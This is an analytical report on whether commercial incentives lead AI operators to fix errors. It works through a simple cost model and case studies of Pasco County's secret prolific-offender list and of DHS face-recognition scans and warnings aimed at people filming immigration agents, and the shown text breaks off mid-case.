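# AI Deployments Whose Operators Gain Nothing from Fixing Errors

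## The claim that profit pushes AI toward good behavior

Businesses and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applicants, answer customers, match faces against databases and help decide which insurance claims to pay. These systems make mistakes, and people who study AI disagree about what will reduce them. Some look to regulation, and others to research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Many people inside and outside the industry expect ordinary commerce to bring about much of the improvement. They reason that operators lose by running faulty systems, so buyers will insist on systems that work and sellers will have to supply them.

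The argument that profit pushes AI toward good behavior holds only to the extent that operators lose something when their AI makes errors. Someone who sends out a million fraudulent messages loses next to nothing when one of them is clumsy. A surveillance program meant to frighten people may frighten them just as well when it picks out the wrong ones. Operators of such systems have little reason to pay for accuracy, so commercial pressure may not improve how their AI behaves.

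In this report, the *operator* is the person or organization that deploys an AI system and decides its purpose. The *developer* is the company or group that trains the model the operator uses. A *third party* is anyone else the system affects, including paying customers and strangers. An *error* is a wrong classification, a false statement, or a harmful act that the operator did not ask for.

In those terms, the claim describes a loop. When the system makes an error, the operator loses money or customers, so it demands a fix or moves to another supplier. The developer improves the model to keep the business, the next version makes fewer errors, and the loop repeats. An operator that loses nothing from an error has no reason to demand a fix or switch suppliers.

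### Who makes the argument

Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the claim plainly on stage in December 2025. According to WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compared the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test studies. She argued that firms that build their daily work around AI know which product makes fewer things up and produces less harmful content, and have no reason to choose a competitor that scores worse. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said. She has a product to sell, but there is some evidence that buyers switch to products they think are safer, as the loop requires. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward a closer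 relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure than its competitors. Both industries have a lot to lose from a leak or a wrong answer.

In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, limits the claim to companies with a particular kind of customer. He told Kahn that consumer businesses tend to rely on advertising, which gives them an incentive to make products addictive.

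In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the view that superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone. They point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They attribute this to OpenAI releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it over successive versions, rather than to any single discovery. They compare this process to how earlier engineers improved cars and planes.

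Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, put more weight on the developer's own judgment. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told a press event in Paris, as Fortune (2023) reported. In an interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI with airliners, which took decades of careful engineering to become safe. He also said that Meta tries to do the right thing, though it makes mistakes and cannot always predict side effects. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died through trial and error in aviation. An airline that keeps crashing will sell fewer tickets, but people whose faces a camera scans or whose inboxes fill with spam are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

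In online discussions, people who worry about AI risk call this idea "alignment by default." One contributor has split it into three theses. The strongest holds that ordinary training techniques will produce aligned AI. A weaker one, "default market," holds that techniques alone may fall short but that companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products will solve the problem. The weakest adds familiar government tools such as liability law and safety standards. The contributor's rough guesses are 15 percent that techniques are enough, 30 percent that techniques fail but the market succeeds, 20 percent that the market also fails but government succeeds, and 35 percent that something more unusual is needed. The first two add up to a 45 percent chance that the world gets by without government intervention. Another participant replied that markets do not reward harmlessness at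 all, but regulation does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The two computer scientists expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and organizations staying in charge. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and monitoring it, and they expect market forces to drive the change: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their prediction assumes that organizations give a new system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably on lesser ones. In their view, a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" that then breaks traffic laws or steals will be switched off and redesigned long before anyone trusts it with more.

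Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety outcomes and led the market. Cruise deployed more aggressively and was about to shut down. Uber, notorious for a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but its commercial outcome was still undecided. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, and they are probably right about Cruise and Uber. But the sample is four companies, and they say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its license, which was a regulator's decision. The example is therefore better evidence that markets reward safety under regulation than that they do so on their own.

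### The exceptions its proponents allow

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the market will give an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They list American industries in which companies competed by cutting safety: garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies there could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and neither consumers nor workers could easily judge the danger beforehand. Companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear those costs. Very large deployers are another exception, because a careless one could do catastrophic damage before it eventually goes bankrupt.

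Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that did not correct itself is social media. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a user's feed, are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Competition from TikTok pushed rival platforms to rely on them even more. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference from transport mostly by how easily harm can be traced to a product. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to establish whether the car failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing a social harm to a feed is extremely hard, and the research remains contested. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards. In the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

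The essay excludes military AI. It also treats deliberate misuse separately from accidents and does not rely on the market to prevent it. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from phishing (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), so the essay recommends placing the main defenses elsewhere, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. The essay also predicts that people using AI in their own interests will cause harms such as mass surveillance and a polluted information supply. Some deployments that look like counterexamples to the essay's claim therefore fall outside its intended scope, and a fair test would exclude them.

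Other doubts concern the developers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Ten days later, Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that industry insiders think the race among laboratories may be incompatible with safety.

### Aligned with whom

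Much of the disagreement turns on what "good behavior" means, and for whom. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two things that writers on AI often run together. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever that does to other people. It has *social alignment* when its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The plainer names are alignment with the operator and alignment with society. (The paper uses "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and notes that these may be different entities. With today's large models they usually are, hence the separate word "developer.")

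Korinek and Balwit illustrate the distinction with examples. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants fair hiring. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of alignment with the operator, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model that maximizes engagement on a social network. He finds out that it sharply increases political polarization but does not change course. This is a failure of alignment with society, because the model does what Mark wants. In a variant with the same model and the same polarization, Mark is dismayed by the discovery. Korinek and Balwit then count it as a failure of alignment with the operator, because he gave the model too narrow a goal.

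The gap between the two kinds of alignment comes from *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation. The paper's examples include surveillance, manipulating consumers and unfair discrimination among applicants. Korinek and Balwit want someone to weigh the harms to others, but they don't ask for zero externalities, since a system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. They concede that people often disagree about how to weigh these harms. An operator who cared about others as much as about himself would close the gap without outside help, but few operators care that much.

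Commercial pressure pushes AI toward alignment with the operator. An Anthropic executive described to Kahn what wins business customers: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Barnett and colleagues likewise describe progress in following users' instructions. Third parties benefit to the extent that what hurts them also hurts the operator, and for a hospital or an airline that overlap is large.

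### When a fix pays

A simple inequality makes the argument precise. An operator who cares only about money will pay for a fix when

N × r × c > F

Here N is the number of times the operator uses the system, r is how much the fix reduces the error rate, and c is the operator's cost per error, excluding harm to third parties. F is the operator's cost for the fix, which may be engineering, staff to check the output, or the higher price of a better model.

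For example, a fix that lowers the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent prevents 20,000 errors over one million uses. Whether the operator wants the fix depends on c.

| Operator's own cost per error | Worth of the fix to the operator | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100,000 | Pays for any fix that costs less than $100,000 |
| $0 | $0 | Pays nothing, but has no reason to turn down a free fix |
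| −$5 | −$100,000 | Turns down even a free fix |

If an error's cost is below zero, the operator gains from it, as a company does when it wrongly refuses a payment and nobody contests the refusal. If the cost is minus $5 per error, the operator would spend up to $100,000 to keep its errors.

Dividing both sides by N × r gives the cost per error above which a fix pays for itself, F/(N × r). For a $100,000 fix and a million uses, it is $5. With only 10,000 uses it is $500, so a small operator can ignore errors that a large one would pay to remove. The threshold also falls with the price of the fix. If a developer improves a model for its most demanding customers and then ships the new version to everyone, an effect called *spillover*, F drops to almost nothing, and an operator who loses ten cents per error gains from the upgrade. An operator with a negative c, who profits from errors, still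 does not want it. That operator can stay on the old version, or can take an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and remove the improvement.

For society, a fix is worth its price when N × r × (c + e) > F, where e is the cost of each error to third parties. If each error costs the operator nothing (c = 0) and costs other people $50, the 20,000 errors cost other people $1 million. A $100,000 fix would be worth ten times its price to society, but the operator would not buy it. Liability and fines raise c by making the operator pay part of e, as regulation did in the industries that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

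All this assumes that the operator can see its errors. An operator that never checks the output, or whose errors nobody can trace, behaves as though c were zero, whatever its true value.

An operator may also value two kinds of error very differently. A *false positive* flags someone or something the system should have left alone. A *false negative* misses someone or something it should have flagged. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alerts. Both kinds of error hurt a hospital. But if an operator loses $50 on each miss and nothing on a false alarm, it has a reason to make the system flag more readily. If that change results in 1,000 fewer misses and 15,000 more false alarms, the operator saves $50,000 while total errors rise by 14,000. The operator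 has then responded to its losses just as the commercial argument predicts, and third parties are worse off.

Published accuracy figures can hide the same imbalance. LeCun told TIME that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook had risen from about 25 percent to 95 percent in roughly five years. He acknowledged some false positives, but the percentages measure posts caught and don't count posts wrongly removed.

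### Three kinds of operator

Operators who do not fix errors fall into three groups. An *indifferent operator* loses no money from errors, or too little to justify paying for a fix. It means no harm and would accept a better system if it were free. A modest charge per error, or a cheaper fix, could lead it to fix them.

An operator who profits from errors has a negative c. Making fixes cheaper does not help, because even a free fix would lose the operator money. In the example above, the operator would have no reason to fix errors until a penalty took away the whole $5 gain on each one.

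Some operators want the harm itself. A fraudulent message that persuades its victim to pay is not an error under the definition given earlier, because the operator asked for that harm. Such a system can be perfectly aligned with its operator. To the extent that clumsy messages lose the fraudster money, he will look for a better model, and the loop then works in his favor.

The three kinds can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the same 20,000 errors are consistent with either of the first two, and a determined operator will present intended harm as error. Operators' actions after learning of the errors are better evidence of their motives than their own statements, which are weak evidence, as with the two versions of Mark. Even then, a single organization can contain more than one kind, such as managers who do not care and a contractor who earns more when the system gets things wrong.

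Six cases test the claim that profit pushes AI toward good behavior: a sheriff's list of predicted offenders in Pasco County, Florida; face scans of, and warnings to, people who film US immigration agents; fraud by bulk message; spam and machine-written web pages that exist to earn advertising money; unwanted AI bug reports and code sent to open-source software projects; and insurance denials guided by an algorithm. In each, there is some initial reason to think that the operator loses little from at least one kind of error, or gains from it. The two law-enforcement agencies have no customers who could leave, and the open-source contributors leave other people to sort good submissions from bad. Insurers do have paying customers, contracts and regulators, so the claim should hold up better there than in the other five cases. Because the cases come from places where the commercial incentive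 to fix errors looks weakest, they can show how that incentive fails but not how often. Deployments in which a bad answer loses the operator a customer may well be far more common.

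## Pasco County's list of predicted offenders

Pasco County lies just north of Tampa, Florida, and has about half a million residents. Chris Nocco became its sheriff in 2011 and soon announced that deputies would use data to identify likely offenders, find them and "take them out" before they committed crimes. In *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, McGrory and Bedi (2020) used dispatch logs, body-camera video and interviews with former deputies and 21 families to reconstruct what followed. By then the sheriff's office had a 30-person intelligence section with a $2.8 million budget. In five years it had targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18.

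The program added up points under fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the current sense. But an operator's incentive to fix errors does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The office also wrote the formula itself, so it had no supplier trying to sell it a more accurate version, and it received no improvements made for other customers with more to lose from errors.

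### How a person got on the list

The office produced its first list of "prolific offenders" around October 2015. It set out the scoring formula in a 2018 manual, which the civil rights group CAIR Florida later filed in court as an exhibit to its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022). To qualify, a person of any age needed at least two arrests for crimes the office had chosen to focus on, mainly burglary, vehicle theft and violent crime. The score then drew on three years of the county's records.

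| Entry in the person's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime with a firearm, or for homicide, racketeering or human trafficking | 5 |
| Arrest for another violent crime, or for burglary or vehicle theft with a firearm or aggravating circumstances | 4 |
| Arrest for any other burglary or vehicle theft | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft, most drug offenses and some others | 2 |
| Arrest for anything else | 1 |
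| Suspicion, without arrest, of an offense in the first four rows | Half the points |

Gang membership added 10 percent to the total. Missed court dates and probation violations also raised it, as did appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness, a victim or the person who reported the crime. The manual gives no figure for these other increases.

A teenager whom deputies arrest twice for breaking into cars and suspect of two more break-ins scores 3 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 9 points, or 9.9 if the office lists him as a gang member. If prosecutors drop both cases, his score stays the same, because the points came with the arrests. If he then witnesses several crimes and talks to the police about them, his score can go up again.

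Every three months the scoring produced a pool of about 1,800 people. Analysts reviewed the pool by hand and chose 100. They could remove someone whose record did not fit the spirit of the definition, such as a juvenile with several arrests from one incident. The list had 100 places whatever the level of crime, so inclusion depended on rank rather than a fixed degree of risk. Staff also picked two smaller groups without using the score: "district targets," whom they already had grounds to arrest, and "Top 5" offenders, whom they thought central to criminal networks. The office conceded in the manual that a listing "does not guarantee that the individual will reoffend."

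### The visits

The manual required deputies to visit each prolific offender at least once a quarter and tell them they could stop committing crimes or face "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution." According to the manual, this strategy would fail "if the offender does not feel the pressure." The office called it focused deterrence, a policing method that warns a small group of high-risk people to expect swift punishment and usually also offers them help. The office's help consisted mostly of a palm-sized card with the names and telephone numbers of 20 local organizations.

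Deputies made more than 12,500 of these checks between September 2015 and the summer of 2020. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told McGrory and Bedi that his captain had ordered him to make the contacts aggressive enough that people would want to move. When a family would not talk, he said, his team looked for property code violations and would measure the grass with a tape measure. One former deputy described the orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Deputies fined one mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard.

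Rio Wojtecki was 15 when staff made him a Top 5 target, almost a year after his arrest for sneaking into carports and stealing motorized bicycles. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months. They also went to his mother's workplace and checked his gym. One night a deputy told his 19-year-old sister that he would write a citation for missing house numbers unless she let deputies search for Rio. Months later his mother had to go to court over two such tickets and pay $100. The office said that Rio was in a gang but would not show its evidence, and he and his mother denied it.

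Deputies were targeting Robert Jones's teenage son, who may well have met the sheriff's office's criteria for the list. Jones himself was never on it. Deputies looked through a window, saw the boy with a friend who was smoking, and told them to come out, but Jones would not make them. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers recalled. "So we arrested the dad." According to the *Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), which Jones and three other residents filed in federal court, deputies arrested him five times in about six months, and he was never convicted. Three of the arrests were for missing hearings on code citations that he says he never received. He moved his family to a hotel in the middle of the night and then out of the county. The sheriff's office replied that the son had nine cases in under a year and that it would not apologize for addressing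 them.

Rodgers was suing the office when he spoke to the reporters. The office called him and other former employees disgruntled, and said that any breach of policy was his own responsibility. But internal documents support his account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Jones, quotes an email in which a deputy described the aim as getting people "to move away or go to prison." Another deputy wrote in his annual review that his most significant accomplishment was helping to get people, mainly prolific offenders, evicted from 13 addresses, and his supervisor praised him. Opposing lawyers chose these excerpts, but the employees who wrote them at the time were not trying to win a lawsuit.

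### Why the office did not hear about its errors

Commercial AI is supposed to improve because its operators lose something when it makes an error, and so find out about the error. The Pasco office had few ways to find out. According to the Institute for Justice, it did not notify people that they were listed, never published the list and had no procedure for challenging a listing. Many people learned that they were targets when a deputy came to their door, but they could do nothing with the information. The Pasco Sheriff's Office (2021) wrote to people it had selected for a separate, federally funded program for adults. It offered to remove the label after two years without criminal activity and gave a number to call with questions about the criteria, but the letter did not mention an appeal.

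Outsiders could not check the list either. CAIR Florida went to court because the office had refused to release data on the people it listed, even with the names removed. The office had claimed an exemption for active criminal intelligence.

The office's analysts audited the list each quarter to check that everyone on it met the definition of a prolific offender. These audits could catch mistakes in adding up points, but not the false positives that matter here, which are people who met the definition but were never going to commit another crime. In Los Angeles and Chicago, inspectors general from outside the police departments reviewed comparable scoring programs. The Los Angeles inspector general found that half of the 637 people in the database had one violent-crime arrest or none. Both departments dropped their programs, in 2018 and 2019.

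Supervisors in the Pasco office counted visits. A former lieutenant said his superiors wanted to know at the end of every shift how many checks his squad had done, and a former captain said deputies who made too few could lose special assignments. A visit to the wrong house counted as much as a visit to the right one. During the deputies' fifth visit, Sheila Smith told them on camera that her son was under house arrest at his grandmother's home in another county. They came looking for him at least three more times. Correcting an address takes almost no effort, so even an indifferent operator should be willing to do it. Either nobody with authority over the list was listening, or those who had it lost nothing from a pointless visit.

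The office also counted complaints in a way that made errors look rare. In replies published in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, it said seven people had complained of code citations or threats of them out of 12,000 checks, or 0.06 percent. But this divides people by visits, and deputies had gone to about 200 addresses more than ten times each. The calculation also counts everyone the reporters did not reach as satisfied. Two parents told the paper they appreciated the deputies stepping in, and a third was not bothered, but the rest of the 21 families called the tactics unhelpful or unbearable.

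### What the errors cost the office

A bad list should still have hurt the sheriff's results, because deputies who watch the wrong people prevent fewer crimes. The office said the program was working. Property crime fell by 35.6 percent between 2011 and 2019, and residential burglary by 74.4 percent. The reporters found similar declines in property crime at the seven other largest police agencies in the Tampa Bay area. Violent crime per resident rose by 8 percent in Pasco and fell by between 14 and 55 percent in the other seven.

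The sheriff's office answered that several of those agencies also practiced intelligence-led policing, so the regional decline was evidence in its favor. When the Tampa Bay Times asked the agencies, Hillsborough County said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them, while four others said they used no algorithm or predictive analytics to pick out offenders. The sheriff's office also put the rise in violent crime at about 4 percent, using county-wide figures, and attributed part of it to better reporting of rape. Pasco differs from its neighbors in other ways, so a comparison of eight agencies cannot establish what the program did. But it does weaken the sheriff's main evidence, because burglary was falling nearly everywhere in the region and the sheriff could have taken credit for the decline whether the list was accurate or full of errors.

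The lawsuit ended on the eve of trial in December 2024. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the parties state that deputies' checks on the four plaintiffs went beyond what the law allows any visitor to a front door, including visits at night, and interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships and liberty. The sheriff confirmed that he had ended the program and promised not to resume anything substantially similar. The plaintiffs received $105,000. The sheriff denies liability in the agreement, although its recitals come close to admitting that the program violated the Constitution, and the plaintiffs' lawyers describe it as such an admission. The court had earlier found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, leaving for trial how deputies had applied them. In a statement to FOX 13 (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven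 policing program*), the office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it would never apologize.

The $105,000 comes to $8.40 for each of the 12,500 visits and is less than 4 percent of the intelligence section's budget. A risk fund for Florida sheriffs paid it. The office said that a trial could have cost millions in legal fees, so the prospect of litigation probably mattered more to it than the damages. While the program was running, each error cost the office close to nothing. The legal costs came years after the visits, and only because four residents found a law firm willing to fight for more than three years.

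### Whether intimidation needs accuracy

One objection is that if the sheriff wanted to frighten people out of committing crimes, he needed an accurate list whether or not anyone complained, because threats aimed at the wrong people do not deter crime. Economists who study courts have worked out when that is true.

Someone considering a burglary compares the risk of punishment if he goes ahead with the risk if he does not. Let p be the chance that the authorities punish an offender, q the chance that they punish someone who has done nothing, S what the punishment costs the person, and G what the crime would bring him. The threat deters him when

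(p − q) × S > G

The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that punishing the innocent weakens the incentive to obey the law just as letting off the guilty does. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell included this result in the standard economic model of law enforcement. If the authorities miss 60 percent of offenders and wrongly punish 5 percent of everyone else, breaking the law raises a person's chance of punishment by 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Adding ten points to either error rate reduces deterrence by the same amount.

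Suppose that punishment does a person $10,000 worth of harm through fines, lost work and misery, that a burglary is worth $2,000 to the burglar, and that moving to another county costs $2,500. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the authorities catch the same share of offenders each time.

| Targeting | Risk for an offender | Risk for a law-abiding resident | Extra expected cost of offending | Expected cost of staying and obeying the law |
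|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 5% | $3,500 | $500 |
| Careless | 40% | 30% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Blind | 40% | 40% | $0 | $4,000 |

Careful targeting deters the burglary, because offending adds $3,500 in expected punishment for a gain of $2,000. Careless targeting doesn't deter it, but does persuade law-abiding residents to leave, since staying costs them $3,000 and moving costs $2,500. The burglar stays because he expects to lose $4,000 to punishment and gain $2,000 from the crime, and that net loss of $2,000 is less than the cost of moving. So a sheriff who wants less burglary has a strong reason to pay for accuracy, while one who wants certain families gone has little reason to care whether they have done anything.

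An operator can also make up for poor accuracy with harsher punishment. With a gap of only 10 points, a punishment that costs people $35,000 restores the full $3,500 of deterrence. Law-abiding residents who stay then face an expected cost of $10,500. Better accuracy would have cost the operator money, while third parties bear most of the cost of harsher punishment, so an operator who ignores their losses will tend to choose harsher punishment. This stops working only when people are equally likely to be punished whether or not they offend, because then no punishment deters.

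Deputies in Pasco visited people already on the list however they behaved. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years." The office said that a name could come off after a quarterly review, but scores covered the previous three years, so good behavior reduced the risk of a visit slowly. Most residents did not know the formula and could not have adjusted to it. A parent's risk depended more on the child's record than on the parent's own conduct.

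The program may also have deterred targets because frequent visits could have raised the chance that deputies would catch them at their next burglary. That threat works even on someone deputies already harass, because the arrest comes on top of the harassment. The simple formula leaves this out, since it allows for only one punishment. No study has measured this effect well. Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022), in *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff’s Office’s Focused Deterrence Strategy*, reviewed the later, federally funded lists and found little evidence that people on them faced more certain punishment. They did not evaluate the original list, and noted that it might not count as focused deterrence because the office offered its targets no treatment or health services.

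The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas reached a similar conclusion from far more violent cases. In his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, he distinguishes selective violence, which armed groups direct at individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which they direct at people for belonging to a village or an ethnic group. He argues that indiscriminate violence usually fails to control a population, because obedience does not make anyone safer and the other side can offer protection. Selective violence works better but requires information about individuals, which armed groups get largely from civilians who inform on one another.

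The parallel is limited because Pasco had no rival army for residents to join, and a citation for long grass is far less severe than a massacre. Two of Kalyvas's qualifications still apply. First, he treats campaigns to remove or destroy a population separately, because the people who run them don't seek its obedience and so don't need to reward it. Second, he holds that selection has to be credible more than it has to be correct. An armed group can make a fair number of mistakes as long as people believe it chooses its targets for a reason. A secret list of 100 names, backed by a formula, can look careful for years, and neighbors who see five patrol cars outside a house will tend to assume that somebody inside did something wrong. Secrecy therefore reduced the office's need for accuracy by hiding errors from the people who might have corrected them and by maintaining the impression that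 there were few.

Silencing a group takes even less information about individuals. If officials pick 50 of a protest group's 1,000 members at random and cause each of them $10,000 worth of trouble, every member faces a 5 percent risk, with an expected cost of $500, and anyone who values taking part at less than that will quit. The officials do not need to know who organized the protests or whether anyone broke a law. But they must target only members, because quitting would not help if outsiders faced the same risk. Officers who want people to stop filming them are in a similar position, and face recognition that misidentifies someone holding a camera could still serve their purpose.

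## Face scans and warnings to people who film immigration agents

Since May 2025, US immigration agents have been able to look up a person's name by scanning their face with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to Jon McCray Jones, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin, the app compares a face with about 200 million images from federal biometric systems, passport and visa records, and state driver's license photographs. The agent sees the person's name, date of birth and other data, and the government keeps the new scan for up to 15 years, even if the person is a citizen.

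Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit described in Law & Crime's *Kristi Noem, DHS violated 1st Amendment by using facial recognition software* (2026). That is roughly 400 searches a day. Agents routinely scanned people they had no plan to arrest, according to the lawsuit. Since November 2025 agents have also had an app called Mobile Companion, which reads license plates and can bring up addresses, travel patterns and associates.

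### Why a large search can return the wrong name

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a set of numbers and scores how closely they resemble the numbers for a stored image. Two strangers occasionally score as a match. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in a billion comparisons. Unlocking a phone with a face takes one comparison, so the risk of a false match is negligible. Searching 200 million images takes 200 million comparisons, which would produce one false match every five searches on average. If strangers matched once in ten million comparisons, each search would produce an average of 20.

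If the database holds a clear photograph of the person being scanned, that photograph will usually score highest and the app will show her name first. The app is most likely to misidentify her when her photograph is missing or old, or when the agent photographs her at an angle in bad light, because a stranger's photograph may then score highest. The operator can require a higher score before the app shows a name, which reduces false positives but makes the app miss more people who are in the database. McCray Jones adds that error rates are higher for Black and brown people.

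In Oregon in 2025, the app gave two different names for a woman agents had detained during a raid, and both were wrong. The account comes from a CBP official's testimony, obtained for 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Because the names differed, agents could have known the app had failed before they knew who she was. Agents could catch some errors in a few seconds by scanning people twice and distrusting results that don't match.

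ICE has instead told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, 404 Media reported. McCray Jones attributes this description to Representative Bennie Thompson, the ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee, so it is a lawmaker's account of ICE's position, not a published rule. If agents follow it, they will miss many of their errors by disregarding the documents most likely to reveal them.

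### What agents told observers in Maine

On January 20, 2026, ICE began a sweep in Maine that it called Operation Catch of the Day. DHS said it had a list of 1,400 people to arrest and had caught more than 200 in the first week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine ICE Protesters Sue Noem, Claiming First Amendment Wrongs* (2026). Residents went out to watch and film the arrests, which is legal from a safe distance.

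Elinor Hilton was filming agents outside a Home Depot on January 21 when they photographed her and her license plate. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that represents Hilton, alleges that one agent told her that she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist if she kept "coming to things like this" and that agents would come to her house that night. Two days later, Colleen Fagan, a social worker, asked a masked agent why he was taking her information. In her video, he answers that "we have a nice little database" and that she is now "considered a domestic terrorist."

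The complaint also describes a woman in Westbrook who followed an agent's car, which led her to her own home. An agent then walked up to her holding a phone and said, "This is a warning. We know you live right here."

Hilton and Fagan sued DHS on February 23, arguing that it was punishing them for exercising their First Amendment rights. They want to represent everyone in Maine who peacefully observed or recorded immigration operations and whose personal information agents collect as a result. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* (2026) lists the class as pending. Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) added Polyxenia Pantos and Carlyn Williams as plaintiffs in April.

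The plaintiffs say the warnings changed their behavior. Hilton slept somewhere else that night, as Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*. She now observes less often, does not take her own car, and parks several blocks from her home and her relatives' homes. She left her personal phone behind on a trip in case agents detained her and searched it. Fagan worries about a no-fly list and about her job. According to the plaintiffs' later filings, Hilton and Fagan have cut back or taken precautions, while Williams and Pantos have stopped observing. But Hilton also told a reporter that attempts to stop her made documenting the arrests seem more important.

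### The department's denial and the court's ruling

The Department of Homeland Security told Joffe-Block, "There is NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS," but said it does monitor, investigate and refer threats, assaults and obstruction of its officers. Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, told a congressional hearing that no database was tracking US citizens.

The department's denial could be literally true even if it keeps observers on file under another label. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters* cites a Reuters report in which two ICE officials confirmed that the agency was compiling names, photographs, license plates and descriptions of suspicious conduct in an internal system. That report is harder to reconcile with Lyons's broader statement than with the department's denial. Tom Homan, the president's immigration adviser,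 had said on television in January that he wanted a database of people arrested for interference, impeding and assault, though he said people had a right to protest.

In court, the government's lawyer said that what happened was not proper. Officials reported that they had found neither woman in any database and that nobody had investigated either of them, although ICE still had photographs.

On March 23, Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that he found evidence that agents had twice acted contrary to formal DHS policy, but none that they were following an informal policy set by the department's leaders. He also saw no evidence that a database of observers existed or that the two women were in one, and he called the requested order too broad. But he wrote that he was not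 condoning what the videos "confirm occurred," and he noted that the government had denied in its court papers only that the women were in a database, not that one existed. He left the question of whether DHS had violated their rights for later.

The plaintiffs then obtained internal documents and questioned officials under oath. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on October 2, gives their account of what they learned:

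- An agent who had warned Williams about a domestic terrorism watchlist then entered her in an investigative database. Border officers later detained her and Pantos, her spouse, because of that record.
- The same agent labeled other observers "professional protestors."
- When one team reported what it was doing with observers, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home."
- The witness whom the department chose to testify on its behalf said that agents may lead observers to their homes, and that threatening to designate someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique.

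These are one side's allegations, based on evidence about two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. In their motion, the plaintiffs seek a narrower order than the one Woodcock refused. The order would correct Williams's record, protect the plaintiffs from penalties based on the information collected, and bar agents from threatening them with watchlists or leading them to their homes because they observed agents. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists the plaintiffs' October 16 reply but no decision on the motion.

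### Identifying someone and warning her

ICE has an incentive to identify people correctly when its agents use a scan to decide whom to detain. A wrong match takes up agents' time and a detention place for someone ICE may have no right to deport, and it may lead to a lawsuit. If the app mistakes a deportable person for a citizen, agents may let him go. However, a person whom agents wrongly detain loses far more than ICE does, and ICE loses least when nobody recognizes the mistake.

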